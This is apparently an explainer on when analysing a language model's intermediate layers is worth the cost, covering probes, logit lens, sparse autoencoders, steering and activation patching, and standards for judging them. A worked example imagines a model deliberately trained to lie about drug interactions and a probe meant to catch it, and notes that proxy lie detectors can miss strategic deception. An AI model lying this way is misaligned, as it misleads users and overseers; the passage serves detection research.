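# How to judge whether analysing a language model's intermediate layers is worth the cost

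## What is an intermediate-layer analysis, and what standards have been proposed for it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Claude and ChatGPT run on such models. The model computes these probabilities through billions of arithmetic operations in a fixed order, and anyone who has the model's files can record the results at any stage. An intermediate-layer analysis reads or alters the intermediate results to learn about the model.

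Interpretability is the field that develops such methods. Its researchers hope to learn things that a model's text does not show, such as whether a correct answer rests on sound steps or on a shortcut, or whether training left behind an unwanted behaviour. These analyses take labour, data and computing time, while reading the text takes almost none. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed standards for deciding when the extra effort is worthwhile.

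### From text to prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors up through the layers. Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

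Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens (never later ones). The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each vector separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the perceptron contributed there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position an activation. Ten tokens of text give 340 activations in Gemma, or 870,400 numbers, and not one of them comes with a label.

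After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the program uses only the last position to continue the text, because only that position has access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

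*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a viewer for activations, uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At the bottom of the stack of layers, the vector for "Dallas" holds little besides the identity of that token. Zahedi and colleagues translated the activation at each layer into a ranked list of words. At the "Dallas" position, "Texas" already ranks high at layer 6, although "Dallas" ranks first until layer 28. At the last position, the word "is", the top word is "Texas" at layer 25 and becomes "Austin" only in later layers.

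So a middle layer can yield a word that isn't in the transcript. The model may have worked out the state first and the capital second, but Zahedi and colleagues warn that a readable word may play no part in the computation, since later layers can overwrite it or make no use of it. They also warn that information that matters may not be readable as a word at all.

### The main methods

Linear probes, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation readers read a model's activations without changing them. Steering vectors and activation patching change the activations while the model runs.

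A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher chose beforehand, such as whether a text is in Spanish. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activation at some layer for each, and fits a simple statistical model to tell them apart. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives the usual form for a probe that flags hazards: $P(\text{hazard} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$. Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the weights $w$ and offset $b$ are found by fitting, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Scott Alexander notes in a lay guide on Astral Codex Ten that a probe is only as good as its examples. A probe for "cat" fitted on texts about pets may miss cats in a biology paper.

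The logit lens, by contrast, needs no examples and no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, computing $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$, where norm is the model's own final rescaling step. The result ranks the vocabulary as the model would if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). In early layers it often returns gibberish. According to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for newcomers, this happens because layers also change the coordinates in which they store information, and $W_U$ fits only the final ones. Refined versions therefore translate the activation first. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by a matrix that records how a small change at that layer shifts the final vector, on average over many prompts. Anthropic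 introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and it produced the Dallas readings above.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions in training, without being given a list of properties or words. It takes in an activation and rewrites it as a sum, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, of directions $d_i$ from the dictionary, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one activation. The few directions left are the active "features". A person, or another language model, looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses a label for it. The usual reason for using a sparse autoencoder is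 that a single neuron (one number in the network) seems to respond to many unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire has recently disputed that for modern models, in work that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*, so the rationale is less secure than older introductions suggest.

An activation reader is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give theirs a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They add the recorded activations to the reader's own vectors at the placeholders, and the reader writes an answer. Training it requires questions with known answers. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this requirement. In the design of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce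 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model turns an activation into a description and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the squared distance between the original and the copy is small. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this use of English with the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions can falsely mention details that the text never contained, a fault they call confabulation.

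To make a steering vector, researchers record a model's activations on prompts that show some trait and on prompts that lack it, then subtract the second average from the first. Two prompts can be enough. They add the difference $d$ to the activations $h$ as the model generates text, $h' = h + \alpha d$. The value of $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. The inputs are the contrasting prompts and $\alpha$, and the output is the altered model's text.

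Activation patching also changes the computation, but it uses activations from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation, at one layer and position, replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. One swap gives little information, so researchers usually repeat the procedure across layers, positions and pairs of prompts and report how far the output moved each time.

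All these are white-box methods, which need access to the model's activations, gradients or weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that outsiders can use most of them only on models with published weights, although much of the safety concern is about powerful models whose weights are not public. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. The simplest is to ask the model. Another is to write the opening of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it.

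### Three purposes

Researchers use intermediate-layer analysis to understand a mechanism, detect a property or change behaviour, and evidence that is sufficient for one of these purposes can be irrelevant to another.

A claim about a mechanism, such as that Gemma reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas", is a claim about causes, and reading activations alone cannot establish it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a ladder of three kinds of question borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a request. An accurate probe shows that refusal is correlated with certain activations, but not that the layer containing them computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both. If changing the activations makes refusals more or less frequent, that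 supports a causal claim, but only for the prompts and changes tested, and it doesn't settle whether this is the only mechanism or one of several. The counterfactual question of whether a different activation would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt is the hardest to answer.

A probe used only for detection has to meet a lower standard. A barometer gives useful warning of storms even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a probe can be a good detector even if it picks up only a by-product of what it detects, provided the by-product still appears in the conditions where people will rely on the probe. The relevant evidence is the rate of misses and false alarms on new cases, preferably ones quite unlike the training examples.

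Finally, a study that aims to change behaviour needs to measure the change in what the model writes, over many prompts, and check that the model has not become worse at other tasks. An explanation of why the change works is welcome but optional. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises researchers to choose their method by the goal of the study. Lee and colleagues divide the uses slightly differently and set a standard for each. Claims should be falsifiable when used to repair known faults, reproducible when used to detect hidden ones, and predictive when used to anticipate new ones.

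### The proposed standards

Six standards recur in the debate. They come from different authors, and they overlap.

1. The analysis should supply information that a person with the full text, including any visible reasoning, could not get from that text.
2. Altering what the analysis found should alter the output in the way the finding implies.
3. The finding should commit its authors in advance to predictions that could turn out false.
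4. The analysis should help with a downstream task, which Samuel Marks, in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, defines as a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability ("make the model more honest" qualifies, "find the circuit for honesty" does not).
5. It should do better than the best method that never looks inside the model, when both start from the same materials.
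6. It should lead the people responsible for a model's safety to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which is a narrower form of what Orgad and colleagues call actionability.

Marks wants practical tasks because an insight from interpretability research may be an illusion, or may be real but unimportant. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks because its main concern is models that do not exist yet. Researchers therefore need something they can measure on current models that would indicate progress. Comparing white-box tools with black-box methods guards against what *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool may seem to uncover a secret that the model would have revealed if asked. Marks goes further in *principles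 for picking practical interpretability projects* and expects ordinary machine-learning techniques to be the better choice when a problem is easy to see in a model's behaviour.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a team trains a chat model to answer some questions about drug interactions falsely and the rest correctly. A model deliberately given a flaw like this is called a model organism, and it is useful because the team knows which answers are false. The team fits a linear probe to the activations at the end of each answer and claims that the probe detects lying. On new answers, the probe flags 90 of 100 false ones and 5 of 100 true ones.

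The probe meets the first standard for most readers, since nothing in the conversation shows that the answers are false. A pharmacist would catch many of them, so the size of the gain depends on the reader. Next the team subtracts the probe's direction from the activations while the model answers. The model gives the same false answers, so the probe fails the causal standard. The team had also written down a prediction that if the probe responds to lying, it should not fire when the model writes dialogue for a dishonest character in a story, because a storyteller deceives nobody. The probe fires on the story. The claim that it "detects lying" was therefore too strong, and the evidence still supports only something like "detects statements that conflict with what the model would otherwise answer".

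The probe does better on the practical task of holding back false answers before a pharmacy's customers see them. It stops nine in ten. Google DeepMind's warning about proxies still applies, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in the model's reasoning would score very well on a benchmark made of such cases and miss strategic deception. Someone then gives the same questions and answers to a second, ordinary model and asks it which answers are wrong. This baseline outperforms the probe, catching 96 of the 100 false answers, also with 5 false alarms, and it needs no access to activations. The probe also doesn't affect any safety decision, because the company withdraws the flawed model based on the second model's check alone.

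How serious these results are depends on what the analysis is for. For a detector, the failed causal test matters little, but the lost comparison with the second model matters a great deal, even before counting the hours spent labelling data. For an account of how the model produces falsehoods, the failed causal test matters much more, because a direction whose removal changes nothing does not explain them. The lost comparison matters little here, since the second model's ability to spot a wrong answer about drug interactions has no bearing on how the first model arrived at it. Researchers who disagree about how strict the standards should be are often judging the same kind of evidence for different purposes.

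## Does the layer reveal anything that the text does not?

The first of the six standards is that a layer should reveal information that a reader could not get from the full text. The layers lie between two texts, the prompt and the model's answer, and can be compared with either. A layer can hold a good deal of information that the answer leaves out, but it can't hold more about any target than the prompt does, whatever the model's size or training. Whether a layer is worth reading therefore depends on how hard it is for a given reader to get the same information from the prompt.

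### The limit set by the input

The limit comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $T$ be the target that a researcher wants to predict, such as whether a statement is true, and let $I$ be the full input. A model with fixed weights computes each layer $H$ from the input alone, so $H = \Phi(I)$ for some function $\Phi$. This computation can lose or rearrange information about $T$, but it cannot add any.

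Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proves the version that applies to probes. A common score for a probe that predicts a number is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that its predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Of all the predictions that anyone could make from $I$, the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[T \mid I]$ has the smallest squared error. A probe $g$ on the layer outputs $g(\Phi(I))$, which is also a prediction made from $I$. Its error therefore can't be smaller, and

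$$R_H^2 \le 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The theorem compares the layer with the best possible prediction from the text, made by a reader who already has all the relevant knowledge. It is therefore consistent with models learning things in training. A layer may well reveal that "Lyon is the capital of France" is false, which nothing in the sentence itself shows, but a reader who knows the relevant geography could tell this from the sentence alone. Real readers and simple computer programs often predict less well than that reader.

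The inequality also applies between the layer and the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) consider a model that must answer a question with "YES" or "NO". The model uses all the numbers in its last activation to compute the difference between its scores for the two words, and its answer depends only on that difference. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. Some gap between layer and answer is therefore normal, and showing that one exists proves little without measuring how large it is and what it consists of.

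### Information that is there but hard to extract

The list of moves in a chess game fixes the final position, but most people would rather look at the board. In the sense of the theorem the board adds nothing to the list. It does save the reader the work of replaying the game, and a layer can be useful in the same way. Xu and colleagues made this idea precise in 2020 under the name of usable information. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear ones. The usable information that $X$ carries about $T$ is

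$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves, first without $X$ and then with it. Ordinary information about a target can only fall from one processing step to the next. Usable information can rise, because a model may turn something that takes a long calculation into something that a linear probe reads off directly. The measure is always relative to a reader, though. For a family of predictors strong enough to do the calculation itself, the layer has no advantage over the prompt.

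How much a layer reveals can vary greatly within one model. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations at every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (not a transformer), as inputs for 32 standard tasks of classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. The last layer is probably too specialised for the model's training objective to work as well on other tasks. These results can help someone choose which layer to read, but they don't show whether reading any layer is better than reading the text, because the study compared layers only with each other.

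Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, regard the dependence on a predictor as a defect. They warn that a probe's loss can violate the data-processing inequality, and that it varies with the target's complexity and scale as well as with what the activations contain. They instead compress activations into a small set of discrete codes and compute the mutual information between codes, which measures how much one code reduces uncertainty about another. They found that models keep information about correct continuations that they do not output. Compression also discards information, however. The results are meaningful only when compared within one experiment, and they describe averages over many prompts, not single conversations.

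Most researchers still use probes but try to choose a fair comparison. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what a layer $H$ adds to a baseline $B$. The researcher trains one probe on $B$ alone and another on $B$ and $H$ together. For a numerical target, the layer's contribution is the difference $R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B$. Hewitt and colleagues used the model's word vectors, before any context enters, as the baseline, and found that deeper layers add more than earlier comparisons had suggested. Those studies compared a probe on the layer with a separate probe on the word vectors, so a layer scored lower for losing details of word identity, even if it had gained information from the context.

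### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has its own parameters and training data, so a flexible enough probe can succeed by learning the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give this as the reason for keeping probes simple. They also show that the usual linear probe belongs to a small class of simple probes whose results do not depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its information.

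Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much the probe contributes. Suppose the real task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task every distinct word gets a label at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. No knowledge of grammar helps with that. A probe that does well must have memorised which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

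$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On this task Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Selectivity can change how to interpret a probe's high accuracy. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In the early layers of models that process English, linear probes recovered the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity stayed close to zero. For inflection, accuracy was mostly above 0.9 and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that the layers encode inflection in a stable form and that surface correlations explain most of the success with dictionary forms.

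That conclusion is probably too harsh on the dictionary forms, because looking up a word's dictionary form is very like looking up its random label. *Probing via Prompting* raises the general difficulty. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The measure assumes that activations cannot help with random labels. But a random label that belongs to a word is still a function of the word, so a layer that preserves word identity makes the control task easier. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to look further and doesn't by itself show that the layer lacks the property. (Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights is a separate control.)

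### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe can be perfectly selective and still tell us nothing new, if the property is obvious from the wording. Garg's remedy is to place each probe score between two reference points. The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the best score that anyone can reach from a declared set of simple inputs $O$, such as the letters in a place name. The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the best score from the full input, and the data-processing inequality guarantees that no probe on a layer can exceed it. The distance between them, $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$, is the headroom. Only the part of the probe's score above the floor, $R_H^2 - \rho_O^2$, can count as evidence of something beyond the simple inputs, and the headroom is the most that this part could be. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

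$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

$U$ is 1 when a probe recovers everything the input supports, 0 when it does no better than the simple inputs, and negative when it does worse. A probe with a raw score of 0.6 recovers 91% of the headroom if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65, but none of it if the floor is also 0.6.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies of one effect. To weight the studies properly, the model has to infer how much they truly differ, which the input doesn't state. A probe for the studies' combined precision scored 0.64 on familiar data but 0.40 on new data, where random error dominated and the model's own prediction error was twelve times as high. The new data was less informative, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$ changed little,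 from 0.78 to 0.82, which means the model was extracting about the same share of the information available. Conditional probing has no ceiling, so it would have shown only that the gain fell by about half, which could be mistaken for a breakdown in the model's internal account of the problem.

The board game Othello shows what a floor can do to a well-known result. Two players place black and white discs, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Its creators fitted probes for the state of each square (black, white or empty) and took their success as evidence that the model represents the board. Garg's floor uses only which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago. It describes the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc, and it predicts the true state with an accuracy of 0.80,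 where always guessing the commonest state would give 0.46. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe on the layers reached 0.74, so, with accuracy in place of $R^2$,

$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30.$$

A negative value means that this probe's accuracy gives no evidence that the model tracks flips, not that the layer contains less than the list of discs. A nonlinear probe on the activations reached an accuracy of 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. A linear probe reached 0.99 and recovered 92% when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. So the model does represent the effect of flips, relative to whose turn it is.

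The figure of −0.30 depends on the type of predictor used for the floor and, even more, on the choice of $O$. Garg let the floor use a nonlinear predictor while the probe was linear. With linear predictors on both sides, the floor drops to 0.76 and $U$ to −0.07, and adding the layer to the disc information changes accuracy by only −0.001. The conclusion is the same, but the deficit nearly disappears. If the floor uses only the move number and the square's position, it is 0.62, and the same probe has a $U$ of +0.33. Garg therefore recommends declaring the simple inputs before seeing any probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single choice is obvious.

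### Four published claims

The Othello claim was one of four influential claims that Garg re-examined. The others were that Llama-2 models represent the coordinates of places, that models represent whether a statement is true, and that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For these three, the floor came from short sequences of letters in the text, plus short sequences of words for truth and user attributes, without using a language model. The table gives $R^2$ for places and accuracy for everything else. Ranges cover different models or attributes.

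| Target | Floor | Probe | $U$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 | Holds |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 | Holds |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 | Names suffice |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | Disc placement suffices |
| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | Holds |
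| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Holds |
| User attributes | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom | Undecided |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about its location, but the probes predict location much better than spelling alone does for the world and for the US. In New York City, names often include a borough or a street number, and the probes do no better than a program that uses such cues.

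For truth, the strongest evidence comes from training a probe on one topic and testing it on another. Garg trained the text-only predictor on statements such as that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It did no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 0.97. Within the number statements, the wording alone gives 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested there shows very little. Transfer can also fail. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 on one model, getting nearly every answer backwards, and 0.55 on a bigger one. The good results came from training sets that mixed opposites.

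The claim that the model forms a picture of its users held up worst, although Garg didn't refute it. In the published data, language models played users with a given attribute and wrote it into the conversation, so a simple count of words and letters predicts the attribute about as well as the probes do. Testing the claim would require conversations in which users don't reveal the attribute.

Garg could not estimate the ceiling for places, truth and users and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive $U$. The floors are probably too low, which raises $U$. A larger concern is that the floor comes from a reader who knows very little, whereas anyone with an atlas can find a town's coordinates from its name. The surviving claims therefore show that the layers provide information that spelling doesn't. This matters for understanding the model, but it gives an educated person no new information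 about the world.

### Facts about the model itself

Intermediate layers may reveal more about how a particular model will behave, which a reader can't look up in a reference book. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) examines safety classifiers, models that label content as safe or unsafe, and uses probes to find cases where a classifier departs from the policy of the company using it. Earlier critics had found that simple word sequences detect malicious prompts about as well as probes do, but probes were better at finding the classifiers' own mistakes. A predictor based on the text caught between 7% and 56% of the unsafe items that a classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset, while a probe on the classifier's activations caught between 29% and 81%. The probe led by more than 21 percentage points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

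A predictor that counts words is still a weak baseline. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one in *Masked by Consensus*, the activations of a different language model reading the same question. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared three models of similar size on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. If a model's layers hold information about its chances of answering correctly that other models' layers lack, its own activations should give better predictions. On the full test sets, they mostly did not. The models get largely the same questions right and wrong (they agree on about 80% of the factual ones), so a probe on one model also predicts another's results.

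Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own layers now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in every pairing they tested, but no advantage on mathematics. This fits the idea that retrieving a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any competent reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is. An advantage of 5% on the minority of questions where models differ is a small gain from access to the activations.

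### What models encode and what they say

The most ambitious claims compare a layer with the model's own output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as $K$, the fraction of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to a question in which the correct answer gets the higher score. $K$ measures external knowledge when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when they come from a probe. The model has hidden knowledge if its internal $K$ exceeds its best external $K$ by a statistically significant margin.

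The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. They compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma's most probable answer by far was "BMW". In eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probability of writing the answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, the probability of calling it true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe gave its highest score to "Volvo Buses",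 which Gemma had not produced once in 1,000 attempts.

Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it. Part of the gap may come from supervision, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues tested one phrasing of each question and no model above 9 billion parameters, because sampling and marking so many answers is expensive.

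Villuri and colleagues doubt that most such gaps require access to the layers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on layer 18, tested on forms of argument that it had not seen in training, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave only 0.76. But the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" gave 0.89 without a probe. This difference always favoured "YES" but tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold for answering "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe's AUC exceeded that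 of the output scores by 0.076 for this model and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because shifting all the scores for a question by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote free answers, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This is a more serious challenge to Gekhman and colleagues' results, because the candidates in *Inside-Out* are also free answers. However, the candidates for any one question are usually of the same kind, such as company names, so they offer fewer such cues.

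*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a large gap between probing and prompting scores can mislead. The tasks were to find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine and to match short stories that illustrate the same proverb. Each method ranked a set of candidates and was scored from 0 to 1. On the sermons, probes on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted to do the ranking. On the stories, both methods scored about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted.

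The paper's controls suggest a simpler explanation, which is that parallel phrases usually stand close together. A baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, above the probe, and adding the activations left that score unchanged. The prompts also listed the candidates in random order so that the model could not rely on position, whereas the probes used activations from the whole sermon. The probe's 0.93 and the prompts' 0.18 therefore come from rather different tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the shuffled prompts, so more capable models can find the parallels from the words alone.

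How much of its knowledge a model states also depends on whether it can reason before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and reports that the strongest encode over 95% of them. These models are limited by recall, which fails most often on rare facts and on questions that reverse the order in which a fact usually appears. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning first lets a model give correct answers that are practically unreachable otherwise, even over many attempts. Part of the effect comes from the extra computation, and part from the model recalling related facts as it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues collected short, direct answers. A probe's lead over such answers may shrink once the model can reason in writing, because whatever the reasoning brings out then appears in the text.

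## Does the model use what the analysis finds?

A probe can score far above the baseline set by simple inputs and still detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. Meeting the second standard therefore requires experiments that alter what the analysis found and measure the effect on the model's output. Such experiments have overturned some conclusions drawn from probes, but they can also mislead, and some uses of a probe don't need them.

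### Information that plays no part

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the trained networks still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on networks trained on the same number of examples in mixed tenses scored 80% to 83%. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

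To rule out any help from ordinary language, the researchers gave the networks an artificial task, which was to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted a "c" at a random later point in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with shorter vectors kept less of this information, so a model with more capacity than its task needs may encode a good deal that it never uses.

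These networks were small and did only one task, whereas a language model might use almost any property of a text. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They remove a property from the activations and then run the rest of the model. To remove it, they fit a linear probe for the property, delete the directions that the probe uses, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they count how many words BERT still predicts correctly. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%, and its vectors have 768 numbers.

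| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

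Probes found phrase boundaries quite reliably (guessing gives 59%), but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting the coarse part of speech lowered that accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence that BERT uses them than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 directions at random does nearly as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the accuracy lost after deletion, although six is too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

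BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, which made the task almost trivial. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered its score by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random deletion. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task that the researchers tested.

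### Three tests on a sum

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab introduces causal tests with a tiny network that adds three numbers and has three internal units, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. Suppose that $L_3$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, $L_1$ holds the third, $L_2$ holds a copy of the first, and the output is $L_3 + L_1$. For the input [1, 3, 5], $L_1 = 5$, $L_2 = 1$ and $L_3 = 4$, and the output is 9. A probe on $L_2$ would recover the first number perfectly, even though the network does not use $L_2$ to compute the output.

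Ablation removes a value. Setting $L_3$ to zero changes the output from 9 to 5, while setting $L_2$ to zero leaves it at 9. So $L_3$ is necessary for getting this answer right, and $L_2$ isn't. Ablation doesn't show what $L_3$ holds. The choice of replacement value also matters. Some researchers use zero and others use the average over many inputs, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both can take a model too far from any state it could really be in.

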